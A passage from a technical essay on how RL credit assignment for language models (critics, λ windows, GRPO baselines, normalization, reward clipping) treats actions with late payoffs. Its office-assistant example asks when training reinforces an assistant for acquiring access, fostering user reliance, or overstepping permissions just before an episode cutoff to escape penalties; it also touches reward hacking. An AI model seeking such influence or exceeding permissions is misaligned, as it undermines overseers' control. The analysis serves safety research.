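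Their ablations, which removed one change at a time, suggest that most of the gain came from the critic's starting point. With pretraining but without separate values of λ, the score was 29.4%. The remaining 12.5 points would then be the effect of signal decay, but this comparison may not be valid. A run with λ = 1 for both policy and critic also scored 29.4%, and it matches the run without separate values on three of the four reported measures. If they are the same run, the gap measures the benefit of a short window for the policy and gives no evidence about decay in the critic's targets.

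*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from an overlapping ByteDance team, better separates the effects of pretraining the critic and giving it a separate λ. It combined seven changes to PPO and scored 60 on AIME 2024, compared with 5 for ordinary PPO. Removing only the critic's pretraining lowered the score to 11, which suggests that a critic with a bad start can ruin training even if its targets are sound. Removing only the critic's separate λ lowered the score to 33. These two losses add up to more than the total gain, so the effects of the changes depend on each other.

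In the study by Yuan and colleagues, the policy learned to reason at length while its own window covered only about 20 tokens. The team also varied the policy's λ with the critic's fixed at 1, and the policy scored 34.3% at 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. Within their training budget, giving the policy the observed reward in full (λ = 1) produced the lowest score, presumably because of the extra noise.

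### Windows that grow with the answer

A window of 20 tokens still had a cost. *VAPO* replaced the fixed value with

λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

where l is the length of the answer in tokens and α = 0.05. The window, 1/(1−λ), is then αl, or 5% of the answer. A 400-token answer still gets λ = 0.95, but a 10,000-token answer gets 0.998 and a window of 500 tokens. Without this change the score was 45 instead of 60.

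The wider window mainly lets the actual result affect the credit given to the last few hundred tokens, and bases credit for earlier tokens on how the critic's predictions change over hundreds of tokens rather than twenty. The final reward still barely reaches the beginning of a long answer, so that doesn't explain the improvement. The reward's weight at the first token is (1 − 1/(αl))^l, which for long answers is close to e^(−1/α), or about two in a billion at α = 0.05. Nearly all the credit for early tokens still comes from the critic's predictions.

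Other developers have since chosen larger values of α. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) compared three settings on a small set of mathematics problems. A fixed λ of 0.99 fit the training problems fastest, but accuracy on new problems soon declined. With λ = 1, accuracy did not decline this way, but learning was slower. The paper preferred the third setting, α = 0.4. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) used α = 1.5 in its experiments, and its method was used to train GLM-5.2, a large open model. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tested 0.1, 0.5 and 1.5.

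The table applies these settings to an action at the very start of a long answer that costs 0.1 and brings 1.0 at the end, assuming that the critic predicts none of the payoff:

| α | Used by | Weight of the final reward at the first token | Credit for the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | *VAPO* | 0.000000002 | −0.10 |
| 0.1 | Wei and colleagues | 0.00005 | −0.10 |
| 0.4 | Qi and colleagues | 0.08 | −0.02 |
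| 0.5 | Wei and colleagues | 0.14 | +0.04 |
| 1.5 | Hou and colleagues, Wei and colleagues | 0.51 | +0.41 |

With α = 1.5, training reinforces the action even if the critic misses the payoff completely. Using λ = 1 instead seems to gain little. Wei and colleagues got almost the same scores with both settings on simulated control tasks.

GRPO has no such window, because all the tokens in an attempt share one advantage. Much of today's language-model training uses GRPO or a closely related method, and in those systems only the end of the episode limits how far credit reaches.

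### What a critic can predict

A critic's quality changes during training. In *Li2SAO*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model without pretraining its critic and tracked *explained variance*, the share of the variation in returns that the critic's predictions account for. A critic that always predicts the average scores 0. When policy updates began, the critic did much worse than that, scoring about −3 on mathematics and −5 on tasks where the model could run Python code. It took 20 to 30 more updates to reach zero, and until then the critic's errors were shaping the policy updates.

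On the tasks with Python, this model was 6 points behind one trained with GRPO after 100 steps but 1.4 points ahead after 500. Bai and colleagues attribute the recovery to the critic, which can distinguish a good early plan from a later mistake, while GRPO's single score cannot. This suggests that training might suppress a slow-payoff action at first and reinforce it later. However, the recovery depends on the policy still taking the action sometimes. If early updates make it too rare, the critic has too few examples to learn from.

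Developers may not notice that a critic is missing late payoffs. In one of Qi and colleagues' runs, explained variance quickly approached 1 while training remained unstable. The targets used λ = 0.99, so they consisted largely of the critic's own earlier predictions, which were easy to match. The critic's predictions fit the actual results much less closely.

Wei and colleagues measured this error more directly on a simulated running robot. They estimated the true gradient from about two million attempts and compared it with the average update from each method. The average update from every version with a critic pointed further from the true gradient than GRPO's did, and the gap grew during training for the versions that relied most on the critic. This error is a bias, so larger batches do not remove it.

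Critics may improve. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports that conventional critics for language models do not reliably get better with size. It proposes a critic that reasons in writing before giving an estimate, which predicted more accurately, including on unfamiliar problems. An ordinary critic has to see many cases in which calendar access led to better ratings before it assigns a high value to access. A critic that reasons might infer the connection from general knowledge, and training would then reward an assistant for getting access long before it proved useful.

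The effect of a short window also depends on what the critic can observe. In the office example, calendar access might appear in the assistant's list of tools, and a critic could learn to associate it with later success. The staff's growing habit of relying on the assistant might not appear anywhere in the critic's input. The critic would then make the same predictions with or without the habit, and a short window would suppress the work that built it. Bootstrapping should therefore favor forms of influence the critic can observe, such as permissions and stored files, over those that exist only in people's habits.

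### Hard cuts

A time limit or the end of an episode removes all later rewards, whereas discounting shrinks them gradually. If the episode has T steps, the last reward in the return is r_{T−1}. Actions get no credit for rewards after that, whatever γ is, unless the developer adds a prediction of those rewards at the cutoff.

Whether the cut matters depends on when the agent acts. In a 200-step episode, the action from the running example earns +0.9 during the first 100 steps and −0.1 during the last 100, when its payoff would fall beyond the end. If the policy has no information about how much time is left, and opportunities to act are spread evenly, the average credit is −0.1 + (1 − 100/200) = +0.4. The average reaches zero when the episode is about 111 steps long, so an episode only slightly longer than the delay is enough to reinforce the action. A policy that receives the time left as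 input can learn to take the action early and stop near the end.

In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) distinguish time limits that belong to the task from those that developers impose for convenience. When a task really ends at step T, nothing afterward should count, and they recommend telling the agent how much time remains. Given this information, a simulated one-legged robot rewarded for hopping forward over 300 steps learned to throw itself forward and fall just before the deadline, when falling could no longer reduce its reward. A hard cut excludes late harms as well as late benefits from the reward, so an assistant that oversteps its permissions shortly before the cut may collect the benefit and escape the penalty for the complaints that follow.

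If the time limit is only a convenience, Pardo and colleagues recommend adding the critic's prediction for the last state, γ^{T−t}V(s_T), to the return. In the running example with a cut after 50 steps and γ = 1, this changes the credit from −0.1 to +0.9 if the critic predicts the payoff. Using this method, the hopping robot learned from 200-step episodes to keep going for at least a million steps.

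A critic can learn about sequences of events that no episode is long enough to include, as a small grid world from the same paper shows. One corner gave a reward of 50 and the opposite corner 20, each move subtracted 1, and every episode ended after three steps. An agent that assumed no reward could follow the time limit went to the nearer corner. An agent that bootstrapped at the time limit learned to head for the 50, even from cells too far away to reach it in one episode. Episodes started from random cells, so some began right next to the goal, and the critic learned from these what the nearby cells were worth. When other episodes ended in those cells, the critic used their values to update cells further away, and this repeated across the grid.

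This works only if the short episodes overlap. An office assistant's critic could learn the value of early access from records that start after the assistant has gained access and continue to the good ratings in week seven. If every record starts with a new customer and stops after one week, no chain of records reaches the payoff. The same problem arises when a company stops collecting feedback after a fixed number of days.

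Many PPO implementations also cut experience into fixed-length segments without ending the task. According to *Partial advantage estimator for proximal policy optimization* (2023), the estimates for steps near the end of a segment are especially biased, because few observed rewards follow them. The paper proposes discarding those estimates and training only on the earlier steps.

*Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), also from ByteDance, used a critic to train a model on long chains of reasoning despite a hard window. The model could write answers of up to 24,000 tokens, but the method updated the policy after every 8,000. It therefore trained on the first third of a long answer before the answer had received any reward, and all of that third's credit came from the critic, which learned only from finished answers. The model scored 62 on AIME 2024, slightly above *VAPO*'s 60, and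 training took about 60% less time than with ordinary PPO.

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes cutting answers off with no prediction to stand in for the missing part. The Skywork team limited answers to about 8,000 tokens and gave a reward of 0 to any that ran over. Roughly 40% of answers ran over at first, and these received negative advantages even if their reasoning was heading toward the right result. The model's early progress came from exceeding the limit less often, and accuracy on completed answers began to improve only after about 100 training steps. The team also tried excluding unfinished answers from the update, which removes the unfair penalty but still gives no credit to good early reasoning in a long attempt.

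### Where the episode really ends

A developer's label for an episode does not determine which rewards affect an update. Carlsmith distinguishes the intuitive episode, the unit a developer has in mind, from the incentivized episode, the span over which training pressures the model to optimize. The incentivized episode can be shorter or longer than the intuitive one.

Carlsmith illustrates this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Each day, an agent either takes a reward of 1 for itself or gives 10 to the next day's agent. Always giving earns 10 a day and always taking earns 1. But if each day is a separate episode, taking earns 1 more than giving, whatever happened the day before. Carlsmith describes experiments by Krueger and colleagues (2020) in which simple policy-gradient agents learned to take, so the day was in fact their incentivized episode.

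Carlsmith is unsure whether this always holds. An agent that doesn't know what happened yesterday will get more reward than it expected on days when it receives the 10, and training might then reinforce whatever it does on those days, including giving. With a plain policy gradient, this effect averages out to zero. Under the current policy, today's choice doesn't depend on whether yesterday's agent gave, so the agent is equally likely to receive the 10 whether it gives or takes, and the 10 only adds noise to the update.

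A small code change can reverse the outcome. Suppose the developer follows Pardo and colleagues' advice and adds the critic's prediction at the end of each day. If the critic can see what the agent chose, giving raises the next day's predicted value by 10, so at γ = 1 giving beats taking by 9. The developer may still call each day an episode, but training now rewards a sacrifice that pays off in the next one. Developers who rely on short episodes to prevent influence-seeking could miss this, because bootstrapping at a time limit looks like a routine technical improvement.

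Other algorithms can reinforce behavior that pays off in a later episode without any such change. Some of Krueger and colleagues' agents used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth, and a few of these settled on giving about 90% of the time. Selection among whole agents can also favor payoffs in later episodes. Carlsmith adds that training pushes a language model to do work at each position that helps it predict later tokens, even though someone might regard predicting one token as an episode.

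The episode developers have in mind can also be longer than the one they have built. For example, a company might think of its first two months with a customer as a single task while its software scores each conversation separately.

Carlsmith counts a consequence as part of the incentivized episode only if it actually happens and then affects the gradient, so predicted consequences do not count. By this definition, the incentivized episode for the opening of a 24,000-token answer in *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* ends after 8,000 tokens, but the critic's predictions still reward the opening for preparing what comes later. A human rater who scores a business plan by its likely long-term profit has a similar effect. To work out how much credit a late payoff receives, we therefore need to know both where the observed rewards stop and what the predictions cover.

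## Baselines and normalization

Unlike discounting and short windows, a baseline doesn't reduce the weight of a late reward, and one that depends only on the state doesn't change the average update. However, developers often combine baselines with other operations that do change it, and some of these can make training discourage a useful early action.

### Why a state baseline is neutral

Let b(s) be any baseline that depends on the state s but not on the action. Subtracting it from the return changes the expected update in that state by −b(s) times

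Σ_a π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) = Σ_a ∇π(a|s) = ∇ Σ_a π(a|s) = ∇1 = 0

The first step uses ∇log π = ∇π/π. The last step holds because the probabilities always sum to 1. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the same proof for language models.

The timing of rewards plays no part in this proof, so it holds for a payoff after one step or after a thousand. The baseline doesn't have to be accurate either. Suppose the usual return from a state is 50, and an action with the costs and payoff of the running example raises it by 0.9. If the agent takes the action half the time, each update to the action's log-odds is half the difference between the return and the baseline, with a plus sign if the agent took the action and a minus sign if it didn't:

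| Baseline | Update after taking the action | Update after skipping it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +25.45 | −25.00 | +0.225 |
| 100 | −24.55 | +25.00 | +0.225 |
| 50.45 (the state's value) | +0.225 | +0.225 | +0.225 |

The average update is the same in every row, but with the first two baselines it is a small difference between two large numbers. If random events give the return a standard deviation of 10, the random error in the average update takes about 13,000 attempts to shrink to 0.225, the size of the effect, with no baseline, and about 500 with the state's value as the baseline. A correct baseline therefore makes a late payoff easier to learn from and doesn't suppress slow-payoff behavior.

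Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the noise in an update to three causes: which states the agent visited, which action it chose, and what happened afterward. A baseline reduces only the noise from the choice of action. In their tests on a simulated humanoid robot, with the full discounted return, most of the noise left after subtracting a good baseline came from later events, the source of noise that grows with the horizon.

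Tucker and colleagues also found that learned baselines left much more noise than perfect ones would have. Unlike errors in bootstrapped predictions, errors in a baseline only make learning slower.

GRPO's baseline, the group's average score, includes the attempt being scored, so it depends slightly on that attempt's actions. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that using this baseline is the same as comparing the attempt with the average of the others and multiplying the difference by (G−1)/G, where G is the group size. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) derives the same factor for the expected update. In a group of eight, all credit is therefore 7/8 of what it would be if the baseline excluded the attempt, whether the payoff is early or late. A slightly higher learning rate makes up for this.

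When the baseline is a group average, every step of an attempt gets the same advantage, so many steps receive credit or blame they don't deserve. Cheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution*, measured this early in training on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. About 22.0% of the steps in failed attempts made progress but received negative credit, and about 65.3% of the steps in successful attempts made no real progress but received positive credit. They propose scoring each step by how much closer it brings the agent to the goal.

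These errors are mostly noise, not bias. If a step raises the chance of success, attempts that include it succeed more often than the rest of the group, so its average credit is positive. The misplaced penalties slow learning about useful early steps but don't reverse it.

### Baselines that depend on the action

Suppose a baseline takes the action into account and predicts that an action will raise the return by 0.6, when it actually raises it by 0.9. Subtracting the baseline leaves only 0.3 of credit for the action. If the baseline predicts the whole benefit, no credit is left and the agent can't learn the action. Developers can prevent this by adding a correction term that restores the average gradient.

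Tucker and colleagues found that published code sometimes handled baselines incorrectly. The code for Q-Prop rescaled the main part of the update but not the correction term, which biased the result. Once this was fixed, Q-Prop did no better than a standard method on simulated robots, so its reported advantage had come from the bias. The code for another method fitted the baseline to a batch of attempts and then used it on the same batch. A large enough network can memorize the returns in that batch, including any late payoffs, so that subtracting the baseline removes them all.

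A baseline can also depend on the action indirectly. In the office example, suppose the company compares each rating in week seven with the average for customers who have connected their calendars. This customer connected their calendar because of the assistant's work in the first week, so the comparison removes the benefit of calendar access from the credit for that work. The baseline for a first-week action must use only information available before the action.

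The same problem arises when one attempt changes the scores of others in its group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies such rewards, including a bonus for answering differently from the rest of the group. If the goal is to raise the group's total reward, an attempt should get full credit for what it adds to the others' scores. With the group average as the baseline, the expected update instead gives this effect a weight of −1/(K−1), where K is the group size. In a group of two, both answers get the same bonus for being different, so subtracting the average cancels it.

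Gao and colleagues tested this by training a 9-billion-parameter model to reproduce the spread of human opinion on survey questions. With two answers per question, GRPO converged on the majority answer, and the squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. A corrected baseline lowered the error to 0.08.

The same arithmetic would apply if several attempts shared the benefits of influence. Suppose eight attempts run side by side, and one gives up 0.1 of its score to set up access that adds 1.0 to the score of every attempt, including its own. Its score rises by 0.9, while the others rise by 1.0. Compared with the others, it gets −0.1, so the baseline itself causes training to discourage an action that helped every attempt.

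### Dividing by the standard deviation

The original version of GRPO subtracts the group's average score and then divides by the standard deviation of the scores:

Â_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

The divisor is positive, so it can't change the sign of any credit within a group. But it differs between groups, which changes how much each group counts. Bay and Yearick explain that when answers are graded only as right or wrong, training with large groups maximizes 2 arcsin √p instead of the success rate p. The division raises the weight of a problem the model solves 5% of the time, relative to one it solves half the time, by a factor of about 2.3. In Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems, very easy and very hard problems contribute 24.7% of the update with the division and 13.9% without it.

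*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns that groups in which nearly all attempts get the same result can dominate the updates. This is true of individual attempts but not of whole groups. A lone failure among eight attempts gets an advantage of −2.65, whereas a failure in an evenly split group gets −1. But according to Bay and Yearick's formula, the update from a group of G attempts with k correct answers is proportional to √(k(G−k))/G, which is 0.33 for a 7–1 split and 0.5 for an even one.

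The extra weight on hard problems could help slow-payoff behavior whose reward is a rare success. But dividing by the standard deviation can also do harm when a small penalty is certain and a large payoff is not. Suppose an action always incurs a penalty of 0.1 and brings a payoff of 1.0 only one time in five, for an average gain of 0.1. In a group of eight attempts, one takes the action and the other seven score 0. If the payoff doesn't come, that attempt scores −0.1, which becomes an advantage of −2.65 after dividing by the small standard deviation. If it does, the attempt scores +0.9, and the advantage is +2.65. The division has removed the difference in size between the penalty and the payoff. The average advantage is 0.8 × (−2.65) + 0.2 × 2.65 = −1.59, so training discourages an action that is worth taking. Without the division, the average would be positive.

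This calculation applies to rare actions in groups whose other scores are equal or nearly equal. Other variation in the scores would weaken the effect. Late payoffs are often uncertain, so normalization could plausibly suppress slow-payoff behavior in this way even within a single episode.

Liu and colleagues recommend dropping the division, and call the resulting method Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"). Experiments disagree about whether this improves performance:

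- *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) trained models on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. Without the division, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 85% accuracy, compared with 60% with it. A 3-billion-parameter model scored about the same either way.
- *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) found the opposite on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. After 300 updates, dividing by the standard deviation gave an advantage of about 3 points on easier problems and 7 on harder ones, though the gap later narrowed.
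- *GDPO* (2026) trained a model with separate rewards for making correct tool calls and for using the right format. Ordinary GRPO produced the right format 76% of the time. Without the division, the model never learned it.

None of these experiments involved long delays, and they measured overall performance rather than credit for early actions.

### Groups in which every attempt scores the same

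If all the attempts in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the policy. When answers are scored as right or wrong, this happens with probability p^G + (1−p)^G, where p is the chance that an attempt is right and G is the number of attempts in the group. Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight on Big-Math would have identical scores. Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization (DAPO), a popular variant of GRPO, discards these groups and samples more.

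Suppose a preparatory step raises the chance of success from 1% to 2%. If every attempt in a group skips the step, there is a 92% chance that the group contains no success. If every attempt takes it, the chance is still 85%. Most of the developer's computing therefore goes to groups that give no information about whether the step helps. This slows learning, but giving the step no credit is better than giving it negative credit.

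The situation is worse if the step carries a small immediate penalty. In a failed group, attempts that took the step then score slightly lower than the others. Each of these groups gives the step negative credit, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies it. If the model never succeeds, the penalty is all it can learn about the step.

### Averaging over tokens

The exact policy gradient adds up the contributions of the tokens in an attempt. GRPO instead averages them within each attempt, so tokens in longer attempts count for less. If two attempts have the same advantage, each token in a 1,000-token attempt gets half as much credit as each token in a 500-token attempt.

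Averaging over an attempt's length weakens the reinforcement of careful preparation when that preparation makes a successful attempt longer. It also reduces the penalty per token on long failures. Liu and colleagues argue that some of the growth in answer length during training comes from this averaging rather than better reasoning. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead of the attempt's length, and in their experiments this made incorrect answers much shorter.

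DAPO instead divides by the total number of tokens in all attempts, so every token has equal weight and longer attempts count for more. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), which compares the two formulas, found that a small Qwen model's incorrect answers tended to be longer than its correct ones. With DAPO's averaging, long failures make up a large share of the update.

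### Tool calls with negative credit

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) examines how this affects useful steps in the middle of an attempt. Its main training run used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that could run Python code while solving math problems. Accuracy on test problems rose to 39% after 200 updates, then fell to 27% by update 500, below the 35% of a model trained without tools.

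The system is a multi-turn version of GRPO that bases all credit on the final answer, so a successful tool call gets negative credit if the model later makes a mistake. The paper adds up the credit on all tool-call tokens and proves that, in a group with both correct and incorrect attempts, the total is negative exactly when the incorrect attempts contain more tool-call tokens per turn than the correct ones.

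This can happen even when most attempts succeed. Suppose three correct attempts each have two turns and 100 tool-call tokens, and one incorrect attempt has six turns and 500 tool-call tokens. The method averages scores over turns, and correct and incorrect attempts each account for six turns, so their advantages are +1 and −1 respectively. The total credit for tool calls is 300 − 500 = −200.

Incorrect attempts often contain many calls because models retry after an error. After a failed first call, the model made another call on its next turn 89% of the time, compared with 12% after a successful one. If the final answer is wrong, all the retries get negative credit, including those that fix the error.

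Giving equal weight to each token, rather than to each attempt, makes the total credit more negative. In a comparison of the two weightings on the same 500 batches, switching to equal weight per token turned the total from positive to negative in 73.6% of batches and from negative to positive in 1%. With token weighting, 80.8% of batches had negative total credit.

These figures don't prove that training made tool calls less likely. By the neutrality proof, subtracting the same amount from the credit for every token inside a call has no effect on average, because the model has already started the call by then. Weighting tokens equally is also closer to the exact policy gradient than weighting attempts equally. In the run, the share of attempts that used tools rose from 68% in the first 200 updates to 72% afterward, while the share of calls that ran successfully fell from 69% to 48%. Repeated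 negative updates may have damaged the model's ability to write working calls, but the credit totals alone aren't enough to show this.

The paper's remedy has three parts. If the average advantage of the tool-call tokens for a problem is negative, the system raises all their advantages equally until the average is zero. It also compares attempts with and without tools to adjust the credit for starting a call, and trains the model to imitate calls from earlier successful attempts. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 4.61 points higher than with multi-turn GRPO for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 3.61 points higher for the 3-billion-parameter model.

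For the smaller model, leaving out the first part lowered performance by 2.97 points, so correcting the negative credit seems to account for much of the gain. But this correction is an action-dependent baseline. It adds credit when the model starts a tool call and nothing when it answers directly, which favors tool use whether or not the call helps. As with Q-Prop, some of the improvement may come from a useful bias.

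The attempts in these experiments had at most eight turns, so the results concern steps that make later steps possible within one attempt, such as running a calculation before answering, rather than influence that brings a benefit weeks later.

### A derivation: how later baselines absorb a gain

Influence gained in one episode can raise the scores of all later attempts. The effect of a baseline in this case follows from the formulas, though no experiment described here tests it.

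Suppose an assistant's action lowers its score by 0.1 in the first episode but gives it access that adds 1.0 to every later score. Without the access, four later attempts at a task would have scored 3.0, 3.2, 3.4 and 3.6. With it, they score 4.0, 4.2, 4.4 and 4.6. The baseline, which is the group average, rises from 3.3 to 4.3. Subtracting it removes the entire gain, so the advantages are −0.3, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.3 in both cases.

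A running average of past scores does the same thing more slowly. If each new score has a weight of 0.1, 35% of the gain remains above the average after ten scores and about 0.5% after fifty. Until the average catches up, the gain adds credit to whatever the assistant is doing at the time. As in Carlsmith's example of daily gifts, this extra credit favors no action on average, and none of it reaches the action that gained the access.

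The original action gets credit for later rewards only if its return window covers them. Its baseline comes from the state before the access existed, so the action gets credit of 1.0 for each later score in the window, minus the 0.1 lost in taking it. If the window covers the four scores above, the credit is +3.9, even though the same gain cancels out of the advantages for those later attempts. If the window closed at the end of the first episode, the action gets only −0.1. Removing the baseline from the later attempts wouldn't restore the credit, because their rewards would still fall outside the action's return.

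Even with an open window, a developer could lose the credit for an early action by subtracting a running average from each later rating before adding up the return. If the average covers only this customer, the early action raises it, so the baseline depends on the action. A lasting gain of g per rating then contributes g + 0.9g + 0.81g + …, which sums to 10g even if the gain never ends. This is the same total as discounting the improved ratings at γ = 0.9, even if the developer has set γ to 1.

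## Reward clipping

Reward clipping limits each reward to a fixed range before the training system adds up the return. Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues used the range −1 to 1 in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015). Their deep Q-network (DQN) learned to play many Atari games with the same training settings. It predicted the return of each available action and usually took the one with the highest prediction.

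The games use very different scoring scales. A point in Pong is worth 1, while a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600, so a learning rate that suits one game can be useless in the other. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) measured update sizes across 57 games. The typical size varied between games by a factor of more than a million without clipping and just under ten thousand with it.

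Clipping also changes what the agent learns to maximize. It replaces each reward r with max(−1, min(1, r)), so a reward of 100 counts the same as a reward of 1. Most nonzero rewards in Atari games fall outside this range, so an agent with clipped rewards learns to score often rather than highly. *Jointly Pre-training with Supervised, Autoencoder, and Value Losses for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that in Ms. Pac-Man, a dot worth 10 points and a cherry worth 100 both become 1. In *Observe and Look Further*, Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018) give the example of bowling with a single throw, where any policy that knocks down at least one pin is optimal under clipping. More data doesn't help, because the agent gets the same reward for one pin as for ten.

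### Large payoffs and spread-out payoffs

The running example passes through clipping unchanged, since −0.1 and +1.0 are both within the range. To see an effect, suppose an action leads to 20 steps of extra work that cost 0.1 each, and later brings a total benefit of 10. With γ = 1 and no other rewards, the credit depends on how the benefit arrives:

| Form of the late benefit | True value | Credit after clipping |
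|---|---|---|
| One reward of 10 at step 100 | +8 | −1 |
| A reward of 0.1 at each of 100 steps, starting at step 100 | +8 | +8 |

Clipping cuts the single reward from 10 to 1, which no longer offsets the action's penalty of 2, so training discourages the action. Clipping doesn't change the small rewards. Delay makes no difference here, since the credit would still be −1 if the single reward came at step 21 instead of step 100.

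Influence can bring many small rewards or one large one. In the office example, calendar access might improve every later rating a little, and clipping would not reduce that benefit. But if the company also gave the assistant a reward of 10 when a customer renewed its contract, clipping would remove most of the credit for early work that led to the renewal. Clipping therefore does little to prevent an assistant from learning to build steady reliance, though it may discourage preparation for one large gain.

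Clipping preserves small gains in full only if the total reward at each step stays within the range. If the reward from ratings is already 0.95 and better access would raise it by 0.1, clipping at 1 removes half of the gain, and it removes the whole gain if the reward is already 1.

Clipping can also make a harmful action look good, because it limits losses as well as gains. An action that brings an immediate reward of −5 and 20 later rewards of 0.2 has a true value of −1. Clipping changes the −5 to −1 and leaves the later rewards as they are, so the action's total becomes +3.

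In many tasks, the largest rewards come late. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (Dann and Thangarajah, 2021) gives the example of an investor whose profits grow with the available capital. Clipping ignores delay, but in such tasks it reduces late rewards more than early ones. Influence would fit this pattern if each gain in access made the next one larger.

### Rescaling instead of clipping

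Van Hasselt and colleagues replaced clipping with Pop-Art, which keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the returns the network learns to predict. It trains the network on (Y − μ)/σ, where Y is the original target. Whenever μ and σ change, Pop-Art adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions in the original units stay the same. Within one game, every reward is on the same scale, so a reward of 100 remains a hundred times as valuable as a reward of 1.

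Replacing reward clipping with Pop-Art changed the agent's behavior more than its typical score. Pop-Art scored at least as well as the same algorithm with clipping on 32 of 57 games, and the median difference was only 0.4 percentage points. But in Ms. Pac-Man, the agent with clipping valued ghosts no more than pellets, while the agent with Pop-Art learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher.

In Time Pilot, an agent trained on the true rewards with Pop-Art scored less in the long run than one trained on clipped rewards. The Pop-Art agent rushed to destroy a mothership, which earned many points and opened the next level, while the other agent shot at anything that moved. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute the result partly to the discount factor of 0.99, which limited both agents to rewards in the next dozen seconds or so. Learning from the true rewards therefore doesn't necessarily help an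 agent with a short horizon.

Rescaling matters more when one agent learns every game. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) trained each agent on all 57 games and measured its median score as a percentage of human performance. Removing clipping lowered the score from 59.7% to 0.3% without Pop-Art, but only from 110.7% to 107.0% with it. This version of Pop-Art keeps a separate scale for each game, which changes how much each game counts in training, much as dividing by the group's standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts in GRPO.

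Newer experiments still show this sensitivity to reward scale. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026), a standard actor-critic algorithm scored 0.99 on a small game called Catch. Multiplying the rewards by 1,000 lowered its score to 0.002, while a version with Pop-Art scored 0.996.

### Transformed values and a longer horizon

Pohlen and colleagues also trained on the original rewards, but they compressed the predicted values with the function

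h(z) = sign(z)(√(|z|+1) − 1) + 0.01z

"Observe and Look Further" (Pohlen et al., 2018) trains a network to predict compressed values instead of clipping rewards. To build a training target, the method converts the next state's prediction back to the original scale, adds the reward, and compresses the sum. A value of 1 becomes about 0.42 and a value of 100 becomes about 10, so the network handles smaller numbers but still ranks the larger payoff higher. The paper proves that this leaves the best policy unchanged when actions have predictable results.

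When results are uncertain, the transformation can favor safer options. Suppose an agent can choose between a certain reward of 10 and a one-in-five chance of 100. The gamble is worth 20 on average, but its average compressed value is 2.0, compared with 2.4 for the certain reward, so an agent trained this way would choose the certain 10. The transformation can therefore still count against uncertain late payoffs, though less severely than clipping, which would reduce the gamble's average to 0.2 and the certain reward to 1.

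The same system raised γ from 0.99 to 0.999, extending the effective horizon from 100 steps to 1,000. At this γ, neighboring states have nearly equal values, and an update to one prediction tends to shift the next one too, which can make learning unstable. Pohlen and colleagues added a penalty for changing the next state's prediction. Without this penalty, the agent learned faster at first, but its performance later collapsed.

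The largest version beat an average human on 40 of 42 games. It was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to finish the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards can be several hundred steps apart. It scored 211 in Bowling, while Rainbow, an earlier agent with clipped rewards, scored 30, slightly below random play. The system also learned from human demonstrations, and removing them severely hurt performance on games with rare rewards, so transformed values and the longer horizon don't account for all of these results.

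Keeping large late rewards can create a different problem, as Dann and Thangarajah showed with a game they called Ponglantis. The agent had to score 10 points in Pong before moving on to Atlantis, where rewards were about 1,000 times larger. An agent with Pop-Art made little progress beyond Pong, while one with transformed values got somewhat further. A likely reason is that the first large rewards made Pop-Art divide all its targets by a much bigger number, which nearly erased the signal for playing Pong well. The agent then had trouble learning the skill it needed to reach the large payoff, a problem that clipping avoids.

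### Bounded rewards for language models

Developers of language models often design rewards to be bounded. For mathematics problems, the usual reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. This loses nothing if the developer only wants correct answers. But in a programming task, a pass/fail test gives the same reward to a program that barely works and to one that will be easy to extend. Early work that improves the program gets credit only if it turns a failure into a pass.

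Pass/fail rewards can still reflect a steady benefit. Suppose an assistant's access to files raises its success rate from 60% to 70% over 50 later tasks. This adds five successes on average, and the action that gained access gets credit for all five if its return includes the rewards from those tasks.

Developers have another reason to limit high scores when a reward model assigns them, because a policy can learn to exploit the model's mistakes. A very high score may therefore indicate an error rather than an excellent answer. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) subtract a reference answer's score from each answer's score and pass the difference through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Raising the difference from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to the reward, while raising it from 4 to 8 adds only 0.02.

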